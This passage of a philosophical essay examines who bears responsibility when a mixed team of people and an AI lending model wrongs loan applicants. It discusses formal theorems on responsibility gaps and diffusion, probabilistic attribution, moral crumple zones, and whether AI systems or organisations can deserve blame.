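A different worry is that if everybody is responsible, nobody will feel responsible. Floridi shares this worry that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". He hopes to avoid it by giving each agent full responsibility instead of a small share, since when more people are fully responsible, it is more likely that one of them will urge caution. That is an empirical claim, and psychologists have found that sharing a duty can weaken people's sense of it. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* warns that people may feel less accountable when several AI systems are involved.

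Full responsibility could also make people so cautious that they refuse to act or leave the network, as Floridi admits. A small vendor that had to answer for everything a bank did with its model might stop selling to banks, and applicants whom the model would have helped would lose out. Floridi suggests incentives, comparable to insurance, for taking reasonable risks.

Assigning specific tasks is a better answer to the worry that nobody will feel responsible. *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, a teaching page from the Alan Turing Institute, gives this answer to the charge that group responsibility weakens individual responsibility. Even if nobody can say who is responsible for an AI system's overall behaviour, one can say who had to document the data or assess the risks. A compliance officer will find a monthly report with her name on it harder to ignore than a vague share of responsibility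 for the bank's fairness. The network view then relies on ordinary individual duties, and people can be blamed for neglecting theirs.

Defenders can fairly say that they mainly want repair and prevention, which the bank and the vendor can start on without first settling who was guilty. This could save years of argument. It would also protect the loan officer from becoming a scapegoat, a danger that *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes when it describes the instinct to look for a human culprit.

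The same work describes a human need for a satisfying emotional resolution, and warns that in a system of many AI agents a chain of responsibility may have no single end. An applicant who lost a house she could have afforded may want, besides a cheque and a better model, someone to say "I did this to you, and I was wrong." The network could appoint a person to explain what happened, but that person would just be doing a job. If nobody was at fault, no one can honestly give the applicant that admission, and pressing the officer to make it would add another injustice. But the bank can't know that nobody was at fault until it investigates, and a bank already busy with repairs may welcome a reason not to. Floridi's view doesn't provide one, since he says that individual responsibility for wrongdoing remains when responsibility for the outcome is shared.

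## Can every outcome be traced to one responsible member?

Even if the bank had a complete record of who did what and in what order, it might be unable to name one responsible person. Computer scientists have studied when this happens by defining responsibility precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Their definitions leave out much of what philosophers care about, but the theorems show that a group can lack a single responsible member because of how it divides up its decisions, even when no evidence is missing.

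### Who could have prevented it

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process that led to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. This is a strict reading of "could have done otherwise", the condition that Frankfurt challenged. They consider procedures in which agents act in turn, each agent sees all earlier moves, and nothing happens by chance.

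Naumov and Tao's main example is how a bill becomes law in the United States, with Congress treated as a single agent. Congress can reject a bill or send it to the President, who can sign or veto it. After a veto, Congress can override the President or let the bill die. Suppose Congress passes a bill to fund AI research, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President is responsible for the bill's death because he could have signed it into law. Congress is also responsible because it could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. Psychologists use the same term for the weaker sense of duty people feel when others share it. If the President had signed the bill, only Congress would have been responsible for the new law, because it could have rejected the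 bill, while the President couldn't have stopped Congress from overriding a veto.

Naumov and Tao don't discuss lending, but their definition applies to it. Suppose the AI model can reject an application or pass it to the loan officer, who approves or rejects it.

| What happens | Could the model have guaranteed a different result? | Could the officer? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rejects the application | No, because the officer might have rejected it anyway | No, because she never saw it | Nobody |
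| The model passes it on and the officer rejects it | No | Yes, by approving it | The officer |
| The model passes it on and the officer approves it | Yes, by rejecting it | Yes, by rejecting it | Both |

The first row shows a responsibility gap, and a better log of the team's decisions wouldn't close it. If the bank gave the officer the final decision on every file and the model only made recommendations, she alone would be responsible for every approval and rejection.

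Many American states handle death-row clemency the way the team handles loans. As Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, a state board considers the petition first, and the governor can grant clemency only if the board supports it. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. By this definition, neither the board nor the governor is responsible, because the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency and the governor couldn't overrule the board.

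### Why someone has to be able to decide alone

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure of this kind can avoid diffusion only if it is an "elected dictatorship". This means that, however the process unfolds, it reaches a point where one agent can secure any of the possible outcomes alone.

In the lending team, for example, the model can reject a case. If it passes the file on instead, the officer can approve it. When she does, both she and the model could have prevented the approval. The same thing happens whenever one agent could have secured an outcome but leaves the decision to another, who chooses a different one. To avoid this, a group must give no agent the power to secure any outcome until one agent can choose among all of them.

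With only two agents, the result is stronger, because one of them must be a dictator from the start. Naumov and Tao treat the procedure as a contest to be the first to reach a point where one agent can decide the outcome alone. In any finite two-player game without draws or hidden moves, one player can force a win, so one of the agents can always reach such a point first and then choose any outcome she likes.

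With three agents, who has the power to decide can depend on what happens earlier. For example, a model might send each file to either a junior or a senior officer, who decides it alone. Every decision then has exactly one responsible agent, even though nobody controls the outcome from the start. The model can't make either officer say yes, and neither officer knows which files she will get.

An elected dictatorship can still allow diffusion of responsibility. Congress can secure either outcome from the start, by rejecting a bill or by passing it and overriding any veto. But when a vetoed bill dies, the President shares responsibility.

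Naumov and Tao's companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (IJCAI 2025), proves that when everyone can see the earlier moves, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. One direction is easy to see, because anyone who could have secured any outcome could have prevented the one that occurred. So a procedure without diffusion has no gaps either. The converse is false, since the American veto has diffusion but no gaps.

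The result about gaps is less discouraging if only one outcome is bad. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) describes the launch procedure for American nuclear missiles. The President has to authorise a launch, and then two officers have to turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it. None of them can launch the missiles alone, so this isn't an elected dictatorship. If the missiles aren't launched, nobody is responsible for that, but nobody needs to be, because that outcome isn't bad.

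The bank is in a harder position because it can do wrong both by approving a loan that ruins the borrower and by refusing a qualified applicant. Letting either the model or the officer block a loan gives applicants two protections against a ruinous loan, but it also leaves nobody responsible when the model wrongly turns someone away.

### Responsibility for the gap

One way to close the gap is to add another kind of responsibility. Logicians say that an agent "sees to it" that something happens if its action guarantees the outcome whatever the others do. The clemency board saw to it that the prisoner died, and the lending model saw to it that the applicant got no loan. Naumov counts an agent as responsible if it could have prevented the outcome or saw to it. On this broader definition, the lending model is responsible in the first row of the table. Holding the model responsible may not satisfy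 the applicant. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the owners and manufacturers of artificial agents should probably answer for what those agents do, which in this case again means the bank and the vendor.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, ask who could have prevented the gap. Their example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, no reviewer is responsible, but the chair is responsible for that gap. They call this second-order responsibility. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there may be a second-order gap too. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in a known sequence, then whenever something goes wrong, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than *n*.

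In the lending case, the model is second-order responsible for the rejection because it could have passed the file to the officer, who would then have been responsible if she had rejected it. The manager who chose the workflow is also second-order responsible. She couldn't have guaranteed the applicant a loan, since an officer with the final say might have refused it, but by giving the officer the final say she could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for a refusal. This resembles Miller's claim that people who design a bad decision procedure can be to blame for its results, but the accusation is different. An applicant can fairly tell the manager "you set this up so that nobody would have to answer to me", which is not the same as "you turned me down unfairly".

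The more common response to gaps is to hold a set of agents jointly responsible, normally the smallest set that could have prevented the outcome by coordinating. The model and the officer could have approved the loan together, so they would be jointly responsible for the rejection, even though she never saw the file. Such a set needn't have goals or procedures of its own, unlike the organised groups that List and Pettit consider fit for blame.

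A small team can find its gaps by drawing a tree of possible moves, but a large organisation may not be able to. In their paper on sequential procedures, Jiang and Naumov show that checking a procedure for gaps is "Π₃-complete". Roughly, this means the check is as hard as any question of the form "for every *x*, is there a *y* that works for every *z*?", where each letter stands for a long string of choices. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for such problems in general, and checking for higher-order gaps is even harder.

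### Votes and degrees of responsibility

The theorem about diffusion assumes that people act in turn. When they act at the same time, the strict definition can give strange results. For example, Naumov and Tao say that a majority vote by paper ballot has neither diffusion nor a dictator. This is true with at least three voters, but only because no single voter can guarantee anything, so nobody is responsible.

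Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that works better for votes in their 2004 paper *Responsibility and Blame*. They give each agent who helped to cause an outcome a degree of responsibility,

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the agent's own act decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one voter could change the result. So *k* is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every vote on the winning side is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and those six voters each have a degree of 1.

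The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second, so the measure doesn't divide up a fixed amount of responsibility. But people can still reduce their own responsibility under this measure by recruiting others. If three people are needed to push a boulder off a cliff and exactly three push, each has a degree of 1. If they recruit two more people, each of the five has a degree of 1/3. Zimmerman found this result absurd, so it is better to read the number as a measure of how close an act came to being decisive than as a measure of guilt.

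The measure also depends on what other people would have done, whereas Naumov and Tao's definition requires a strategy that works whatever they do. If the officer would have approved an application that the model rejected, the outcome depended entirely on the model's rejection, and the model's degree of responsibility is 1. The same rejection can therefore fall into a responsibility gap under Naumov and Tao's definition even though the model is fully responsible for it under this measure.

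Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, by averaging the degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one of their guns has a live bullet but not which one. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Since each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

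### When the outcome depends on chance

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility for outcomes that nobody could have prevented with certainty. Two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in the snow. The first has a 20% chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and the second has a 60% chance. They crash if neither stops. Neither brakes, so they are bound to crash.

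If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If only the second had braked, it would have been 0.6, and if only the first had, 0.2. Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each agent makes over every order in which one could add the agents. In each sum below, the first term is the difference a vehicle makes by not braking if the other brakes, and the second is the difference it makes if the other doesn't:

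First vehicle: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second vehicle: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first vehicle bears more responsibility because it had a better chance of stopping and didn't brake. The two figures add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked, and neither vehicle is responsible for that.

This method assigns less responsibility to an agent that can do less, even if the inability is somebody's fault. If the second vehicle's owner had neglected its brakes for years, the vehicle would be assigned less responsibility as a result. Mu and Najib say they aren't trying to formalise moral responsibility, and using their method for that would require including the owner and her earlier choices in the model.

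### Voids and fragments

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees call an outcome for which no individual is responsible a "responsibility void". They have studied voids in votes like the loan committee's, where hardly any member can guarantee a result. So, as Jiang and Naumov explain, Braham and van Hees use a looser test and ask whether a member failed to take the action that would have been *most effective* in preventing the outcome.

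This fills many responsibility voids, but it can mean blaming honest people. Member B of the loan committee, for example, would be blamed for not voting strategically to stop the loan.

Even without voids, responsibility can be *fragmented*, with different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome. Naumov imagines hiring a researcher in AI ethics. His assistant draws up a shortlist that leaves out everyone with a background in ethics, including two candidates who know both ethics and AI. Naumov then picks Jim, who knows neither. The assistant is responsible for the new researcher's ignorance of ethics, and Naumov is responsible for Jim's ignorance of AI. Braham and van Hees proved that, for decisions like the loan committee's, only a dictatorship can avoid both voids and fragmentation.

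Fragmentation often results from a sensible division of labour, so this theorem is less worrying than it sounds. If the model overestimates an applicant's income and the officer misreads her credit record, the bank can explain what each of them got wrong, and the applicant may not need anyone to be responsible for the whole mistake. Fragmentation is a bigger problem when each part looks acceptable by itself. The assistant's shortlist and Naumov's choice from it might each have been reasonable if the other party had acted differently, and then each can say that the other should have checked.

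### The wrong person at the end of the line

A procedure that always identifies one responsible agent may still identify the wrong one. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry, which broke his neck, though he recovered. In their model, only the uncle is responsible for the collision, because he could have prevented it by driving on and the lorry driver could no longer prevent it. The model starts when the light turns yellow, so it leaves out whether the lorry had been following too closely, which most people would want to know.

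The loan officer has a similar problem if the bank gives her the final say. She could have prevented every unfair rejection by approving every application. That counts as a strategy under Naumov and Tao's definition, even though the bank would lose a great deal of money and she would lose her job.

Requiring knowledge helps a little. In 2017 two candidates for Northumberland County Council in England tied and drew straws for the seat. Naumov points out that the loser could technically have won by pulling the other straw. He proposes that, when some information is hidden, a person is responsible only if they also knew which action would have prevented the outcome. This would excuse the officer for failing to pick out the unfair rejections if no single file showed the pattern. But it would also excuse a manager who deliberately avoided looking at the figures, because it doesn't cover what a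 person should have known. And the officer does know that approving everything would prevent unfair rejections. Whether to excuse her for not doing that depends on what the bank could reasonably expect of her, which a tree of possible moves doesn't show.

The order in which people act can be unfair too. In another of Naumov's examples, two self-driving cars will collide if they both slow down or both keep going. If they choose at the same time and crash, neither is responsible. If one chooses first and tells the other, the second car is always responsible for a crash, so there is no gap. A bank could similarly make sure it always had somebody to blame by putting an officer at the end of every process, even if she had little time for each file.

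These definitions also apply to the lending model exactly as they do to the officer. They would make a chess program responsible for winning a game. Calling both the model and the officer "responsible" for an approved loan means only that either could have stopped it. It doesn't show that the model has moral understanding or could deserve blame.

### The Accountability Horizon

A more ambitious theorem appeared in April 2026. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim that when AI systems in certain groups become autonomous enough, no way of assigning responsibility to individual members can be legitimate. By this they mean that it meets four requirements:

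1. Only agents who helped to cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
2. No agent's share is larger than the probability the agent could have given the outcome, considering what it did and knew at the time.
3. At least one agent has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only to groups in which people and AI systems respond to one another in a feedback loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often the system acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and how independent its beliefs are of hers. They also assume that each system's behaviour is a mixture of a part that follows human wishes and a part that doesn't, that the loop settles into a stable state, and that agents can foresee an outcome to some extent exactly when they help to cause it.

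The proof is short. Let Λ be the autonomy of the least autonomous AI system in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain of its outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second requirement, nobody's share can be larger than that either. If the smallest such loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

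For example, if the officer and the model form a loop of two, the limit is 0.5. If the model's autonomy is 0.6, each can bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, and the remaining 0.2 can't go to anyone.

The screening process in the table is exempt, because the model makes its decision without reacting to the officer's. Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples also start below the limit, which is about 0.667 for both. They give an imaginary hospital an autonomy of 0.175 and an imaginary trading firm 0.621. When they raise the trading firm's figure to 0.7, a tenth of the responsibility can't be assigned to any member. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this only checks whether the mathematics is consistent and provides no evidence about real organisations.

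The paper names no journal or conference that has reviewed it, and its argument has at least two serious problems, one of which is its claim about foresight. An AI system's result can be predictable even when its reasoning isn't. If a loop rejects 95% of applicants from some district, the officer can be 95% sure of a rejection without understanding the model. The proof limits how much an agent's information can *improve* a prediction, but the paper uses this as a limit on the prediction itself. One inequality in the appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final bound omits that term.

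The other problem is that the second and fourth requirements conflict even without any AI. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. He could have assigned this outcome a probability of only 1/6, so by the second requirement he can't bear more than 1/6 of the responsibility. Nobody else caused the death, so by the fourth requirement he must bear all of it. He is fully responsible, so the second requirement is wrong. People can be entirely to blame for harm they knew was unlikely if they should not have taken the risk. The example also counts against Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that groups without feedback loops can always meet all four requirements.

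Feedback between people and AI systems may well make harm harder to foresee, which would give some of those involved a better excuse. That is a reason to examine what each of them knew, but it doesn't make individual accountability impossible. Tibebu and Shemtaga also point out that the conflict they describe disappears if we require only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, an approach they associate with ubuntu and Confucian ethics. That wouldn't be enough to support collectivism, because causing harm doesn't by itself make anyone blameworthy, whether a loan officer or an entire bank.

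## Can a mixed human-AI group, or any part of it, be blameworthy?

Individualists ask about each member's contribution, control and knowledge, but on the lending team these questions may not identify anyone to blame. The model had the most influence on the rejections, but it may not understand why it is wrong to turn away qualified people because of the group they belong to, and so it may be unable to deserve blame. The officer does understand this and could deserve blame, but she has a good excuse if she lacked the time and information to see the pattern.

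Their contributions may also be impossible to separate, as Hanson argued about systems that learn from experience. Suppose the officer rejects a borderline applicant after seeing a low score. She might have approved the loan if she had read the file first, but no one can now find out. The bank could have her decide a sample of files without seeing the scores, but that would only show how much the scores affect her decisions in general, not whether the score changed this one.

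It isn't clear whether the vendor's engineers belong to the team. Storrs-Fox also notes that AI members of a group may be easier than people to replicate and to move between roles. Copies of the same model may score applications at forty other banks. If the model deserved blame, a critic would have to say whether the blame belongs to this bank's copy, every copy, or a version the vendor has since withdrawn.

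### The gap, and the person who falls into it

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in a paper about machines that keep learning while in use. When an ordinary machine causes harm, people usually blame the manufacturer for a faulty design or the operator for misuse. If neither was at fault, people accept that nobody is to blame. A learning machine can change the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators can't fully predict or control what it will do. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold them responsible for what they couldn't control.

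A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems called for but no one fairly qualifies. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, describes it as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel is warranted. Without that intuition there is no gap. Nobody is to blame when lightning burns down a barn, but nobody expected to find a culprit either. The gaps in Naumov and Tao's theorems are different because they arise when no one could have guaranteed another outcome. For example, the officer might have had a button that would have stopped a rejection, but no reason to press it.

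Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, point out that if no individual has the knowledge and control of an algorithm's decisions that moral responsibility requires, there may be no collection of individuals that has them either.

But even if the bank can't predict how the model will score the next applicant, or explain the score afterwards, it can still compare rejection rates at the end of the month. The wrong lay in the pattern of rejections, which was easy to measure. A manager who never looked at the figures can't excuse herself by saying that the model's reasoning is opaque. Matthias's argument is stronger for harms that happen once and without warning, such as a crash caused by a manoeuvre that a self-driving car has never made before.

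An organisation under pressure to hold somebody responsible may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system that they barely controlled. This protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve stuck open and let out cooling water, while a light in the control room led the operators to think that it had closed. Accounts of the accident still emphasised operator error.

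The loan officer is exposed to this kind of blame if her name is on the rejection letters. Elish's claim is about whom people blame, which experimenters can test, whereas Matthias's is about who deserves blame, so both could be true of the same case. An officer in a crumple zone might take more than her share of the blame and still deserve some for ignoring complaints.

### Could the model itself deserve blame?

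There would be no gap if the model itself could deserve the blame. Christian List thinks some AI systems might one day deserve it, and in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) he argues for this by comparing them with companies. People make both, and both can have something like beliefs and goals and act on them. He suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. If a company can be responsible without being conscious, as he believes, then a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't rule out its being responsible.

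To qualify as a moral agent, a system would have to meet the same conditions that List sets for companies, including the ability to make moral judgments and act on them. He wants regulators to permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, someone has arranged in advance to take on the liability, or both. A bank would find it much easier to arrange the liability, because the vendor could buy insurance for the lending model now, while nobody knows how to certify that the model functions as a moral agent.

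Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) object to the comparison because companies have human members. When a bank asks whether a scoring rule is fair, it can rely on employees who know what unfairness is, some of them from experience. A model has no such members. List could reply that what matters is how the decision-maker responds to moral reasons, not what it is made of. The dispute is therefore partly about what moral understanding consists of.

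*Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) uses an account by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which divides this capacity into two abilities. A moral agent is *receptive* to moral reasons in its thinking and *reactive* to them in its actions. To test for receptivity, a researcher could tell an AI system that scoring applicants by postcode will shut out one ethnic group, and see whether it objects. She could then change the facts so that postcode is unrelated to ethnicity, and see whether it withdraws the objection. To test for reactivity, she would also need to check whether its recommendations change, since it might express concern and still reject the same people.

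A simple scoring model would fail the researcher's test because it can't take in an objection. A language model might do much better, but some philosophers would remain unconvinced however well it did. Hakli and Mäkelä describe two of them in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). Raffaele Rodogno thinks having certain feelings is part of understanding moral wrong. Robert Sparrow thinks we can hold someone responsible only if it makes sense to reward and punish them, and he doubts that this makes sense for something that can't suffer. The test wouldn't show whether the system felt anything.

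Hakli and Mäkelä see a weakness in arguments of this kind. Each relies on robots lacking some capacity, and engineers can reply that they will build it into the next robot. So Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that the engineers succeed. Their imagined robot is conscious, has emotions, and can reflect on its values and adopt the ones it thinks it has most reason to hold. They argue that it still might not be responsible for what it does, because of how it came to have these capacities.

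Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and developed her values in the ordinary way. Her colleague Beth preferred an easier life until brainwashers, working for their dean, secretly gave her Ann's values. The two women now have the same relevant attitudes and abilities, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä hold that a robot is in Beth's position because somebody else engineered its values.

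The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, while a newly built robot has none to override. That difference seems to matter. The robot looks more like a child, and children don't choose their first values either. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a boy whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, has a crisis after years of killing, and turns into a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell such a story about a robot. But they have already granted that their robot can examine and replace its values, so they need some other reason to treat engineering differently from a strict upbringing.

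They could say that an engineer, unlike a parent, might decide in advance which arguments the robot will find convincing. That would be a good reason to doubt the robot's autonomy, but it is hard to reconcile with Matthias's argument that engineers escape blame because they have too little control over what a learning machine does. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to explain how engineers can have so much control over a machine's values without having enough control over its conduct to be blamed for it.

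### When the bank can be to blame for what its model does

Even if the model can't deserve blame, the bank might. Storrs-Fox's argument about mixed groups explains when:

1. An agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. A dog that dirties the carpet is annoying but not guilty.
2. An organisation can get this grasp from its members, much as the aircraft maker Boeing builds planes through its employees.
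3. Current and near-future AI systems don't have moral grasp, so a mixed group has to get it from its human members.
4. An agent is culpable for a particular act only if it could have brought its moral grasp to bear on that act.
5. So a mixed group is culpable for an act only if humans play a suitable role in bringing it about.

The fourth step is the most important. A surgeon knows right from wrong, but she isn't culpable for what her hand does during an unexpected seizure. Similarly, a bank might employ thousands of decent people and still have no way to apply their decency to lending, because one program scores the applicants, another checks the scores and a third sends the letters. Storrs-Fox concludes that mixed groups may often not be culpable for what they do, however bad it is.

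In his 2024 essay, he promises an account of which roles humans must fill, but he has not yet published one. His talk "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" was on the agenda for the Institute for Ethics in AI's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, held in Oxford in July 2025. The institute's profile page, *David Storrs-Fox*, describes mixed groups as his current research but lists no publication about them.

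The bank's culpability depends on the answer. If a human has to consider each application, the bank can be culpable for rejecting the applications the officer read, but not those she clicked through, so it could reduce its culpability by giving her more files than she can read. If it is enough that some human could have intervened, the condition excludes almost nothing, because somebody can nearly always switch the model off. A more plausible requirement is that somebody with authority over the process had a realistic chance to find out what the model was doing and correct it. The bank would meet this requirement if its managers could compare rejection rates each month, even if no human read any of the files.

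Storrs-Fox's argument seems to give a bank a reason to replace its loan officers, managers and compliance staff with AI systems, since it might then lose the ability to apply moral grasp to its loans and so stop being culpable for them. It would resemble ACME, Piovarchy's company whose constitution forbids it to care about the environment. Storrs-Fox concludes that regulators and company leaders should keep humans in the right places. A critic could also criticize the decision to remove the staff, which people made and could have made differently. A man who gets drunk before driving home and then crashes is to blame for the crash as well as the drinking, even if he could no longer control the car. The bank may likewise be to blame for the discrimination in its lending, provided it could have foreseen something of the kind.

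### The left-handed members

Storrs-Fox argues that in many mixed groups, the only group agent that anyone can hold responsible is the mixed group itself. So it may not be possible to leave out the bank's AI systems and blame its human members as a group agent in their own right. The left-handed employees of a company, for comparison, probably don't form a group agent, because they are coordinated only as part of the whole company and have no goals or actions of their own as left-handers. If AI systems replaced all the right-handed employees, it is hard to see how this could turn the left-handers into a group agent.

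This seems right about employees scattered through an organisation, but some companies will contain a human group that acts on its own. A bank's board might consist entirely of people who meet, vote and adopt policies. A critic could blame the board, rather than the mixed group, for approving the model without asking for test results. But the board didn't reject the applicants, and it may have known little about how the AI systems below it worked. Blaming it for careless approval might leave much of the harm unaccounted for, as blaming individuals did in the infected blood scandal.

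Storrs-Fox also thinks mixed groups can help close responsibility gaps. When an AI system acts as a member of a group agent, its act is also the group's act, so the group is a candidate for blame even if the system can't be. He concludes that we will often have reason to require, as far as possible, that AI agents act only as members of mixed groups. The worst case would be a lending program that belonged to no organisation and was accountable to nobody.

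In their 2019 paper, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that humans and robots can't form collective agents that are morally responsible. This fits their earlier paper, in which they argue that not even all-human groups are responsible in their own right. The members of a group choose its purpose and its way of making decisions, and the group can act only through its members' intentional actions. Hakli and Mäkelä infer that the members keep control and bear the ultimate responsibility.

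Whether or not this argument holds for human groups, it doesn't carry over easily to mixed ones. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves note that robots, unlike groups, can reach a point where they act without continuous human control. A mixed bank may therefore perform some acts without any human member intentionally doing anything at the time. We can't then argue that the human members controlled those acts on the grounds that they performed them.

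*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* also rejects Christian Neuhäuser's proposal that robots in a hybrid agent bear some responsibility for their part in what it does. It argues that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partially responsible either. This is convincing, because something that can't deserve any blame can't deserve part of it. But it doesn't count against Storrs-Fox, whose argument requires only that the bank be culpable and gives the model no share of the blame.

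### Blaming something that may not deserve it

People might have reasons to blame an AI system whether or not it is blameworthy. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) treat these as separate questions. They argue that blaming people does several valuable things, and that if blaming AI systems does enough of the same things, we have some reason to blame AI systems too. Other considerations might outweigh that reason.

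They don't count retribution among the benefits. They doubt that there is anything good in making a guilty party suffer, or that blame could make a present-day AI system suffer, since such systems probably have no painful experiences. They see more promise in blame's effect on future behaviour. An officer who tells an AI assistant that its summary was unfair to an applicant may well get a fairer one. But unless the assistant keeps a record of the exchange, or the vendor uses it in training, the improvement may last no longer than the conversation. She would probably achieve more by complaining to the vendor, which is closer to reporting a fault than to blaming anyone.

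Blaming the system could also make people think less about their own part. In her international relations paper *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) warns of "misplaced responsibility" in war. She traces it to the unexamined assumptions that machines capable of bearing duties already exist and that such machines would look like us. For example, a commander who thinks a targeting system can exercise restraint may feel less need to exercise it himself.

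Erskine believes existing AI tools change how people deliberate and see their own responsibility. The loan officer might talk about "the model's mistake" so often that she stops asking what she should have checked. Altehenger and Menges can accept this, because they claim only that there is *some* reason to blame AI systems. A bank could reduce the danger by assigning every complaint about the model to a named person who has to act on it.

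### Denying that there is a gap

Some philosophers think that responsibility gaps don't exist. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define such a gap as a case in which an artificial agent (a machine or an organisation) did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. If we apply this definition to the lending model, any fitting blame can go to the model or to a human. If the model is a moral agent, it can be blamed. If it isn't, its behaviour was no more blameworthy than a landslide, and what happened was an accident unless a human was at fault.

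They also think philosophers give up the search for a human to blame too early. A drunk driver can be *indirectly* to blame for what he could no longer control. An autonomous machine has no operator, but it always has what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. Although the vendor's engineer was not there when the model rejected an applicant, she was there when someone chose the training data, and may have known that the lenders who supplied it had a poor record.

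This will often be the right answer, but it runs into difficulty when all the enablers were careful too. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would then say that nobody is to blame and that the rejections were a terrible accident. Many people would find that hard to accept after years of discrimination. But feeling strongly about it doesn't show that somebody must be guilty, just as the severe injuries in List's crush of pedestrians don't make it a crime.

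The philosopher David Copp relied on a similar intuition about organisations. He imagined a wrong for which every member had a good excuse or justification, found it implausible that nobody was to blame, and concluded that the organisation must be a moral agent. This argument doesn't work for the lending model, because it would also make a faulty thermostat blameworthy whenever its makers had good excuses. An organisation, unlike the model, has members who can understand moral reasons, which is independent evidence that it might be blameworthy.

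Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to replace the concept of a responsibility gap with that of a "control gap", the difference between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it ought to have, or at least imitate. The lending model affects thousands of loans, so it has a lot of causal control, but it cannot consider fairness. This gap exists before the model rejects anybody, so the bank can find and close it in advance. They say that people have a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable, and they suggest four methods: turning the artificial agent into a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, engineering it for safety, and controlling it socially.

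At the bank, meaningful human control would require an officer with the time and authority to disagree with the model. Safety engineering might mean a program that stops automatic rejections when rejection rates for two groups diverge. The idea also helps a critic looking for someone to blame, because she can ask who knew about the control gap and left it open. But it doesn't help her when everyone took the duty seriously and the harm happened anyway.

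In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues instead that there is too much responsibility. By responsibility he means answerability, which is different from blameworthiness. People are answerable for a harm when it makes sense to ask them to justify their conduct. Kiener argues that someone is answerable if she caused the harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong. Williams's lorry driver meets both conditions because he killed a child and, like anyone who drives, had an obligation to prevent accidents.

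To support this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today but can't, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver took every precaution, but the child still died. The next best thing he can do is to answer to the child's parents by acknowledging his part, explaining what happened and assuring them that he took care. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again.

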